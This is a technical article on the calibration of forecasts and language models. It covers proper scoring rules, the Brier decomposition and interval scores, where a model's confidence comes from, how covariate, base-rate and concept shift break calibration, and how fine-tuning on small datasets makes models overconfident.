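# Calibration of language models under distribution shift and after fine-tuning on small datasets

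## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events occur. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds at every other probability the forecaster uses. The idea developed in weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts in 1950 and Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split that score into parts. It now matters for large language models because people ask them medical and legal questions and need to know which answers to check. A model that is calibrated on its developers' test data can become miscalibrated under distribution shift, when the data it receives in use differ from the data it was trained or calibrated on. It can also become miscalibrated after fine-tuning, or further training, on a small specialised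 dataset.

For a yes-or-no event, write $Y=1$ if the event occurs and $p$ for the stated probability. The forecasts are calibrated if

$$P(Y=1 \mid p) = p$$

for every value of $p$ the forecaster uses. When a language model answers questions, the event is usually "this answer is correct". The definition asks only what happens among cases that received the same number. It does not ask whether the forecaster made good use of the facts of each case, a gap to which Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, draw attention. They also point out that calibration always holds relative to some body of data, so one forecaster can be calibrated for one population and badly off for another.

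Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 80% to each of 50 events and 20% to each of another 50. If 30 events in the first group occur, the 80% forecasts are overconfident, because the true frequency was 60%. If 10 in the second group occur, the 20% forecasts are perfectly calibrated as a group.

Accuracy is the share of correct yes-or-no calls. If we count anything above 50% as a "yes", this forecaster is right 70 times out of 100. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that occur than to those that don't. It is usually measured by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. This forecaster's AUC is 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If every 80% forecast were changed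 to 99%, accuracy and AUC would stay the same, but the forecaster would be far more overconfident.

### Scores for probabilities

The most common measure of miscalibration in machine learning is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ forecasts into bins by stated probability, often ten of equal width, and averages the gap between the mean forecast $\bar p_b$ and the observed frequency $\bar y_b$ in each bin, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts $n_b$:

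$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar p_b \rvert$$

In the example, confidence differs from accuracy by 0.20 for half of the forecasts and matches it for the other half, so ECE is 0.10. The result depends on the choice of bins and is very noisy when there are few forecasts.

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome coded 0 or 1, and lower is better:

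$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score in the example is 0.22. Some authors sum or average the squared errors over all classes, which changes the scale, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, $\log p$ if the event happens and $\log(1-p)$ if it does not. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. Its negative, averaged over cases, is the cross-entropy that most classifiers minimise in training. If an event happens after the forecaster gave it zero probability, the Brier score for that case is 1, its worst possible value, while the log score is minus infinity.

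Both are proper scoring rules. A rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ gets the best expected score by reporting $q$, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. The expected score of reporting $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $p=q$. Compare a rule that simply pays out the probability given to the actual outcome. It looks reasonable, but someone who believes 70% and reports 70% expects $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$, and by reporting 100% the same person expects 0.70. The rule pays for exaggeration.

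In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show what such a rule does to real weather forecasts. They took predictions of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest from an ensemble of five runs of a numerical weather model, each with different starting conditions, and asked how much to widen the spread of the runs. Actual errors were about 1.55 times what the spread implied. Four proper scores gave their best averages at widening factors between 1.62 and 2.41. The linear score, which applies the improper rule just described to a continuous quantity, gave its best average at 0.05, so tuning the forecasts by it would have shrunk a spread that was already too narrow almost to a point.

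Murphy's decomposition explains where a Brier score comes from. Group the forecasts by stated value $p_k$, let $n_k$ be the size of each group and $\bar y_k$ the frequency of the event within it, and let $\bar y$ be the base rate, the frequency over all cases. Then

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

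Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much the frequency of the event differs between the forecaster's groups of cases, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events. In the example, the base rate is 0.40, which gives an uncertainty of 0.24. The score of 0.22 is 0.02 (reliability) − 0.04 (resolution) + 0.24 (uncertainty).

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to read the same terms. Replacing each stated probability with the frequency at which the event occurred after that forecast, so that 80% becomes 60%, lowers the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.20. This drop of 0.02 is the reliability term. A forecaster who always states the base rate scores 0.24, and the resolution term is the difference between that score and 0.20, which is 0.04. When different forecast values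 share a bin, the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because the variation inside each bin leaves a small remainder. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition from the Brier score to proper scores in general.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | AUC | ECE | Brier score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As issued (80% and 20%) | 70% | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.22 | −0.64 |
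| Recalibrated (60% and 20%) | 70% | 0.71 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.59 |
| Always 40% | 60% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.67 |

The last row is a standard example of why good calibration is not enough. A forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because 40% of the events occur. But the forecasts are useless to anyone who already knows the base rate, because they are the same for every case. Resolution is therefore zero and AUC is 0.5. This forecaster has a better ECE than the one who issued 80% and 20%, but does worse on both proper scores.

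A Brier score also has to be compared with a reference. If an event happens 1% of the time, a forecaster who always states 1% gets a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks excellent but reflects no skill. Forecasters therefore often report a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to that of a reference such as the base rate. In the earlier example, the skill score is $1 - 0.22/0.24$, or about 0.08. Gneiting and Raftery note that such skill scores are generally not proper, although Murphy showed that for the Brier score the gain from gaming them shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

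### Forecasts given as intervals

Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as next week's hospital admissions, and arrive as ranges. A central 80% prediction interval runs from a lower end $l$ to an upper end $u$ and leaves a 10% chance on either side. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}(l_t \le y_t \le u_t)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Well-calibrated 80% intervals have coverage near 80%; much lower coverage means that the intervals are too narrow, which is overconfidence again.

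Forecasts can score well on coverage, as on ECE, and still be poor. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a process whose volatility changes from step to step and compared three methods of constructing 95% intervals, each over 100,000 forecasts. All three had coverage within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. One method ignored the current state of the process and used the same wide interval every time, which is the interval equivalent of always stating the base rate. Another produced the narrowest intervals on average, but its interval shrank to a single point exactly when the outcome was most uncertain.

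The interval score tells these recipes apart. For an interval at level $1-\alpha$ it is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u)$$

The interval score is the interval's width plus, if the outcome falls outside the interval, a penalty of $2/\alpha$ times the distance to the nearest endpoint. Lower scores are better, and the score is proper. For example, suppose an 80% interval for admissions runs from 100 to 200, so $\alpha = 0.2$. If 150 people are admitted, the score is 100, the width of the interval. If 230 are admitted, the score is $100 + 10 \times 30 = 400$. In the simulation, the average score was 9.55 for intervals derived from the true conditional distribution, 10.64 for the point-collapsing intervals and 16.09 for the constant intervals.

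Epidemic forecasters usually issue several intervals at once together with a median $m$, and score them with the weighted interval score (WIS):

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12\,\lvert y-m\rvert + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

For the single interval above ($K=1$), with a forecast median of 140 admissions and an actual count of 230, WIS is $(45+40)/1.5$, or about 57 admissions. WIS has the same units as the data, and it equals the absolute error if the forecast is only a median. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) sets out the score for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams as a median and eleven intervals. The log score needs a full distribution, and nobody could define sensible outcome categories for counts that varied so much between places and weeks.

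The choice of score can change which forecast ranks higher. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecast distributions for a count that turned out to be 190, one with mean 60 and a wider spread, the other with mean 80 and a narrower spread. The log score ranks the first higher because its heavier tail gave 190 slightly more probability. The weighted interval score (WIS) ranks the second higher (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its quantiles were closer to 190. The second forecast was probably more useful for planning hospital beds, since its pessimistic scenario of 128 beds was closer to the actual count than the first's 118.

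### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A weather service publishes its probabilities. A language model produces text, and somebody has to decide which number counts as its confidence.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Pretraining fits the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, normally by minimising cross-entropy, which is a proper score. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example inputs paired with desired outputs. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback,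 the reward reflects people's preferences between answers.

The most direct source of a model's confidence is its token probabilities. For tasks with a fixed set of labels, Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, multiply the probabilities of the tokens that spell out each label and divide by the total over all labels. For free answers, a common choice is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which keeps long answers from getting low confidence just because of their length. In a variant called P(True), the model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false, and the probability of the token for "true" is taken as the confidence.

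These numbers depend heavily on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question sets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the prompt before it. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. AUC also rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the prompt had changed how the answers ranked against each other, which a simple rescaling could not undo.

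Verbalised confidence is a probability that the model writes out in its answer, so obtaining it requires no access to the model's internals. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that, for the chat models of that year, it often had half the ECE of probabilities estimated by sampling, and that asking for several candidate answers first reduced the error further. On science exam questions, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.23 when it gave one guess and 0.07 when it gave four. Small models do much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

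A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for confidence as a number, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, with a two-point penalty for a wrong answer. The three measures were only weakly correlated, with coefficients between −0.07 and 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or more, and in about a quarter of those cases the model still chose to pass.

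Output consistency is the share of answers that agree when a model is asked the same question repeatedly, for example ten or twenty times, with some randomness in the sampling. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and measuring how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Both methods take ten or twenty times the computation of a single answer, and both indicate high confidence when a model repeats the same mistake every time.

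The remaining source is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, which are the numbers its layers compute while processing the text. Probes can pick up information that the model's stated confidence lacks. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports AUCs of 0.6 to 0.8 for probes on questions where the models' stated confidence was close to guessing. It is harder to tell what a probe has learned. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether repeated answers would disagree, which is not the same as whether they would be wrong. In nine of eleven tests on factual recall, the probe at the earliest informative layer did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question, so some of the early signal may come from questions that look hard.

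Access to the model often determines which confidence method is used. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods, 16 of which need the model's internal numbers and so work only on open models.

### Why a proper score should come first

Estienne and colleagues argue for comparing systems with proper scores rather than ECE, because probabilities exist to support decisions. A proper score is, by construction, the loss from the best decision one can make by taking the stated probabilities at face value. ECE measures only one factor in that loss.

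Suppose each event in the earlier example of 100 forecasts causes a loss of 100 unless the user pays 30 for protection beforehand. Protection is then worth buying whenever the probability exceeds 30%. A user of the 80%-and-20% forecasts buys protection fifty times and suffers ten losses, for a total of 2,500. A user of the constant 40% forecast buys it every time and pays 3,000, so the miscalibrated forecasts are more useful. If protection costs 70 instead, the constant forecast is more useful. Its user never buys protection and loses 4,000, while the user of the other forecasts loses 4,500, because they still buy protection for the fifty events forecast at 80%, which happen only 60% of the time. Miscalibration does harm when the threshold for action falls between the stated probability and the true frequency. The Brier score amounts to an equally weighted average of the losses over all such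 thresholds, so it can measure both miscalibration and the failure to separate likely events from unlikely ones on one scale.

Estienne and colleagues find that ECE and Brier score conflict in the published results of Tian and colleagues. For Claude 1 on trivia questions, after a one-parameter rescaling of both signals, verbalised confidence had a better ECE than the sampled probabilities (0.059 against 0.079) but a clearly worse Brier score (0.160 against 0.117). Estienne and colleagues say the signal with the lower Brier score should be chosen in such cases. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, however, the same model's verbalised confidence was better on both measures.

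Any model can have a low ECE despite poor resolution. Ghosh and colleagues show this on 842 questions for which they had all three of their signals: verbalised confidence, output consistency and a probe. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly. Verbalised confidence had about half the ECE of output consistency (0.033 against 0.068), but it also had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). After correction on separate questions, the verbalised values had gathered near the base rate, much like those of the forecaster who always says 40%. The probe's Brier score was between the other two, and its ECE fell from 0.050 to 0.034 when the number of bins was reduced from fifteen to ten. These are small models from a single family, so the ranking of the signals may not hold for larger ones.

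Ferrer and Ramos would drop calibration measures from the evaluation of finished systems and keep them only as a diagnostic for developers. That seems right for choosing between two systems, but a developer who wants to improve one still needs to measure calibration and resolution separately, because they have different remedies. Zhu and Ebert write in their notes on forecast verification that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability (calibration) but cannot improve resolution. The correction needs examples that resemble the cases the system will encounter in use. Ferrer and Ramos warn that when the examples differ from those cases, calibration appears to suffer more than discrimination.

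## How a change in the inputs breaks calibration

A forecaster is calibrated relative to a particular population, so it can lose calibration when the population changes, even if the forecaster stays the same. The type of miscalibration, and whether it can be corrected, depend on which part of the population changed.

Suppose a model reads the notes of patients who come to a clinic with a cough and states the probability that each has influenza. Write $x$ for the notes, and $Y=1$ if the patient has influenza. The population is a joint distribution of notes and diagnoses, which factors in two ways:

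$$P(x,Y) = P(x)\,P(Y\mid x) = P(Y)\,P(x\mid Y)$$

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$, the mix of inputs | $P(Y\mid x)$ | A nursing home starts sending its residents to the clinic. Patients with the same notes have the same chance of influenza as before. |
| Base-rate shift | $P(Y)$, the frequency of the outcome | $P(x\mid Y)$ | The season ends, and the share of patients with influenza falls from 30% to 5%. Those who have it show the same symptoms as in winter. |
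| Concept shift | $P(Y\mid x)$, the relation between input and outcome | Nothing in particular | A new strain spreads that rarely causes fever, so a fever no longer points to influenza as strongly. |

Base-rate shift is also called label shift, prior shift or prevalence shift. Like concept shift, it changes $P(Y\mid x)$, since a patient with a fever is less likely to have influenza in July than in January. But the new base rate alone determines the whole change, whereas under concept shift the relation between input and label can change in any way for any input.

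### When covariate shift does no harm

A model might give a 60% probability of influenza to everyone with a fever and aching muscles, whatever their age. At first, half of these patients are young and half are old, and 80% of the young and 40% of the old have influenza. The average is 60%, so the forecasts are calibrated. If a nursing home then sends its residents and nine in ten of the patients with these symptoms are old, only $0.1 \times 80\% + 0.9 \times 40\% = 44\%$ of them have influenza. The 60% forecast is now too high because the mix of ages has changed, even though the risk within each age group is the same.

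In general, the frequency of the event among cases forecast at $p$ is the average of their true probabilities:

$$P_{\text{new}}(Y=1 \mid p) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[\,P(Y=1\mid x)\;\big|\;p(x)=p\,\big]$$

A model that outputs the exact $P(Y=1\mid x)$ for every patient therefore stays calibrated however the mix of patients changes, because every term in the average equals $p$. A cruder model stays calibrated if the mix of patients behind each predicted probability stays the same, even if some probabilities come up more often. Accuracy can still fall in both cases. If the new patients are harder to diagnose, a good model outputs probabilities near 50% more often and is right less often.

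This reasoning assumes that the new inputs resemble some of the old ones. If the training data held nothing similar, the model may not have learned how notes relate to influenza for the new inputs, even if the true relation hasn't changed. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, found this problem in language models that act as judges and state the probability that another model's answer is correct. They applied corrections fitted on one kind of task to another, using eight kinds that ranged from school mathematics to code. Reweighting the old examples to resemble the new ones works when the two overlap, but here a simple classifier could tell the questions of any two tasks apart almost perfectly, and reweighting left the mean Brier score at 0.362.

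### The base-rate correction

Let $\pi$ be the old base rate. Bayes' rule gives the odds of influenza for a patient with notes $x$:

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid Y=1)}{P(x\mid Y=0)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first factor on the right measures how much more common such notes are among patients with influenza than among the others. Under base-rate shift it stays the same while $\pi$ becomes $\pi'$. Dividing the new odds by the old therefore cancels it, and the corrected forecast $p'$ follows from the old forecast $p$:

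$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

When the base rate falls from 30% to 5%, the base-rate odds fall from $0.30/0.70 = 0.429$ to $0.05/0.95 = 0.053$, so every forecast's odds are multiplied by 0.123. A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5, which become 0.184, or a probability of about 16%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 winter patients, 300 have influenza and 700 do not. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 receive a forecast of 60%, and 60 of those 100 have influenza. The forecast then goes to 60 of the 300 patients with influenza and 40 of the 700 without it. Of 1,000 summer patients, 50 have influenza and 950 do not. At those rates, the forecast goes to about 10 patients with influenza and 54 without it, so about 16% of the patients who receive it have influenza.

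A forecast of 90% should become 53%, and one of 10% should become 1.3%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) expresses the correction as a constant added to the log-odds of every forecast (here −2.10). The guide also works through a shift in the other direction, which leaves the uncorrected model underconfident. AUC doesn't reveal the miscalibration in either case. It stays the same because the distribution of forecasts is unchanged among patients with influenza and among those without.

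The correction works only if $P(x\mid Y)$ stays the same for both outcomes, which is a strong assumption. Influenza may well produce the same symptoms in summer, but the patients without influenza probably differ, with more hay fever and fewer winter viruses. The old forecasts must also have been calibrated, and the user must know the old and new base rates.

Marco Saerens and colleagues published a procedure in 2002 for estimating an unknown new base rate from unlabelled inputs. It corrects all the forecasts using a guess at the new rate, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate converges. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested this on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a list of options. They resampled five labelled text datasets so that only the class frequencies changed.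 Jev has no training base rate for these tasks, so they used its average prediction on a separate set of examples instead.

The procedure lowered ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and by 1.8 on hate speech, the two datasets on which Jev was initially worst calibrated. It made no clear difference on the other three. Recalibration with labelled examples helped far more, and the shifts added less miscalibration than Jev already had. Jev also gave the right answer a probability of exactly zero on between 0.4% and 7% of examples, depending on the dataset. A base-rate correction can't fix these because it multiplies the odds, which are zero.

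Applying the correction to the wrong kind of shift can make forecasts worse. When Afrin and Shihab simulated a pure base-rate shift, the correction lowered the judges' mean Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and knowing the true new rate would have lowered it to 0.173. But when they moved the judges between real tasks, it was the only method they tried that had a worse average Brier score than the raw forecasts (by 0.023, with an uncertainty range that included zero). It made the forecasts worse in 49% of 448 transfers.

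### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

Concept shift can raise or lower the true frequency behind a forecast by any amount. If a new strain of a disease rarely causes fever, a model trained on the old strain will overestimate the probability of infection for patients with fever and underestimate it for the rest. Multiplying all the odds by the same number can't correct both errors.

No method can find the right correction from the inputs alone, as Afrin and Shihab show in a short proof. They compare two scenarios in which every new case has the same input, but the event follows a quarter of the time in one and three quarters of the time in the other. A method that uses only old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs has the same data in both scenarios, so it must give the same probability $q$. Its error is $\lvert q-\tfrac14\rvert$ in the first and $\lvert q-\tfrac34\rvert$ in the second,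 and the larger of the two is at least $\tfrac14$, however elaborate the method.

In that example the inputs carry no information about the outcome rate at all. A more realistic monitor would notice that something had changed and still not know what. Suppose that in winter 30% of the clinic's patients have influenza, and that fever occurs in 80% of those patients and 20% of the others. Then 38% of all patients have a fever, and 63% of the feverish ones have influenza. Some months later the share with a fever has dropped to 23%. Each kind of shift can explain the drop:

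| Explanation | Patients with influenza | Chance of influenza given a fever |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: fewer feverish patients, same risk for each | 22% | 63% |
| Base-rate shift: less influenza, same symptoms | 5% | 17% |
| Concept shift: as much influenza, but fever in only 30% of its cases | 30% | 39% |

The model should leave its forecast for a feverish patient unchanged in the first case, cut it to about a quarter in the second and to well under two thirds in the third. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that, without further assumptions, old labelled data and new inputs determine a classifier's accuracy on the new population only if they also determine the new $P(Y\mid x)$. They construct a case in which the same data fit both covariate shift and base-rate shift, with a different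 error rate under each, so no method can estimate the error rate correctly in both. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that collecting more unlabelled data makes the estimate of the input distribution more precise but leaves the labelling rule as uncertain as before.

Even knowing the accuracy on the new population would not be enough to determine the calibration error. Afrin and Shihab describe a judge that gives half of the answers a 25% probability of being correct and the other half 75%. These probabilities are exactly right in one population but reversed in another, where the answers rated at 25% are correct 75% of the time. Half of all answers are correct in both populations, and the distribution of scores is the same, but the average calibration error is zero in the first and 0.5 in the second.

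*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a probe that reads the activations of a video-and-language model and predicts whether the model has seen enough of a clip to answer a question. The probe's ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 in-domain and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, the probe was right 14% of the time at its old decision threshold and would have been right 87% of the time at a threshold chosen for the new data. Estimating the new base rate without labels could not have fixed the probe, because the estimate would have started from the share of positive calls at the old threshold, which no longer worked.

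### Ovadia and colleagues

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google and DeepMind (2019) ran what was, to their knowledge, the first rigorous large-scale comparison of neural networks' probabilities under shift. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, they trained classifiers that were small by today's standards and tested them on data increasingly unlike the training data. They rotated and shifted handwritten digits. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths to photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For text, they trained a network on posts from ten newsgroups and tested it on posts from ten others. For advertising clicks, they replaced a growing share of the input features with random values.

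The study compared plain networks with several methods for improving their probabilities. Temperature scaling rescales a trained model's confidence by one number fitted to held-out examples. Dropout switches off random parts of the network on each of many passes and averages the predictions. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points. The table gives the median ECE across the shifted versions of three datasets, followed by the upper quartile, which reflects the harsher shifts.

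| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Calibration got worse with every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling gave good probabilities on ordinary test data and under mild shift, but did worse than other methods under larger shifts, and on the advertising data it was worse than no correction. Ensembles did best under shift on the photographs and the newsgroup text, and five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger number. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. On the advertising data, dropout had the lowest ECE, although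 the ensemble had the better Brier score until the shift became severe. A method that learns a distribution over the network's weights did best on the digits, but the researchers struggled to make it work on anything larger.

The corruptions are covariate shift, since a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Calibration still failed because the networks had not learned how blur affects the evidence in an image. The failure was more obvious with completely unfamiliar inputs. Most of the digit classifiers gave confident answers for images that were not digits.

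*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later work in which larger models and larger pretraining datasets tended to improve out-of-domain calibration as well as accuracy. But corrections fitted to clean data can still fail when the inputs change. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for geographic data, temperature scaling raised one model's ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 when clouds covered the satellite images.

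*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted a correction to language models' confidence on one group of languages or tasks and tested it on another. When the languages changed, its main method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08, against 0.14 for raw token probabilities. A variant with strong in-domain results did worse than the raw probabilities when it was fitted on one kind of mathematics problem and tested on another.

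### QuantSightBench and unfamiliar scales

Most tests of language models' forecasts use yes-or-no questions. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) instead used 1,000 questions about quantities, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. They generated the questions from news articles, and the questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. They tested 11 models whose documented training data ended before September 2025. In the main setting, each model could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% prediction interval.

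No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error for each figure is a little over one percentage point, so the shortfall is not due to chance, though the order of the top three might be. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors from the same company.

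Because the answers range from fractions to millions, Qin and Andriushchenko computed the interval score on a log scale. An interval from 100 to 200 gets the same width penalty as one from 1 million to 2 million, and a miss adds a penalty of 20 times its distance on the log scale. Some models with similar coverage had different scores. GPT-5.1 covered slightly fewer outcomes than GPT-5.4 (74.6%) but scored clearly better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide intervals that still missed 32% of the answers.

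All the models tended to give wider intervals when their central estimates were further off, but they did not widen them enough. Coverage fell from about 86% on questions where a model searched once to 65% where it searched five times, probably because models search more on harder questions. GPT-5.4's coverage dropped to 68.2% when the prompt did not specify a confidence level. In a separate test without search, more reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.

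Most models had coverage above 80% for answers between 1 and 10, but below 65% for answers above 100,000, where several were below 50%. Some models also had poor log interval scores on answers between 0 and 1, many of which are rates or proportions. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale. One plausible reason is that very large quantities are less common in their training data.

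But the benchmark does not measure distribution shift. Nobody recorded how often each magnitude appeared in training, and questions with large answers may differ in subject and difficulty as well as size. Sorting questions by their answers also creates a bias, because unexpectedly high values are overrepresented among the largest answers. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would tend to miss more than 10% of the largest answers. A fair test would sort questions by something known in advance, such as last year's value, and compare familiar and unfamiliar scales at equal difficulty.

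The later dates prevent a model from having memorised the answers, but the questions may still be familiar. A question about next quarter's sales can closely resemble thousands of earlier ones. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) makes this point about time-series models, which forecast from past numbers and are not language models. Familiarity with a kind of series changed which of these models ranked first, even on data from after training. Language models also give intervals that are too narrow on questions that do not involve forecasting. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), 99% intervals on rough-estimation questions contained the true answer only 65% of the time. Much of the shortfall in QuantSightBench could therefore be ordinary overconfidence.

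Newer models have the same weakness. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models synthetic datasets and asked them to estimate the effect of one variable on another, with 95% intervals. The intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time on both of the benchmark's exams, and were the weakest part of every model's work, including Claude Fable 5.1's and GPT-6 Astra's. Three quarters of the misses came from intervals that were centred correctly but too narrow. The models were estimating fixed quantities rather than forecasting, but unlike QuantSightBench, *CausalDS* deliberately varies the quality of the data. On the harder exam, where nearly all the data were noisy, GPT-6 Astra passed the largest share of the right-or-wrong tasks but came fourth overall because its intervals were poor.

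## What ordinary fine-tuning does to a model's confidence

Unlike distribution shift, fine-tuning changes the model itself, and it can make a well-calibrated model overconfident even on new data similar to its training set. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, a proper score, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data used to calculate it. During training, those data are the training examples. A large model can memorise a few hundred examples, and once it gets them all right, the confidence that matches its accuracy on them is 100%.

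### Confidence rises after accuracy has stopped

If the model gives the correct label a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$. Its slope with respect to the label's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, is $p-1$. The slope is zero only at $p=1$, so training keeps raising the probability long after the correct label has become the most probable one. The model also becomes more confident on new cases, but its accuracy need not change, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can change the model's confidence without changing which label is most probable.

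Suppose a model chooses between two labels, has memorised its training set and gets 80% of new cases right. For simplicity, let it have the same confidence in every answer:

| Confidence | Loss on training examples | Loss on new cases | Calibration error on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.19 |

The training loss falls with each row of the table, while the loss on new cases nearly doubles. This is more likely with a small dataset because the model can memorise it more easily and developers usually train on it several times.

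*Small Data, Big Decisions* (2020) describes the same pattern in image classifiers. A large network could memorise the smaller subsets of ImageNet photographs within a few thousand training steps. Its cross-entropy on held-out photographs then got much worse, but its error rate stayed roughly flat. Correcting the network's confidence afterwards made the cross-entropy as stable as the error rate.

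### Early findings on pretrained models

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues found that starting from a pretrained model improved calibration. In 2021, Mohta and Raffel showed in *The impact of domain shift on the calibration of fine-tuned models* that this benefit shrinks when the pretraining and fine-tuning data come from different domains.

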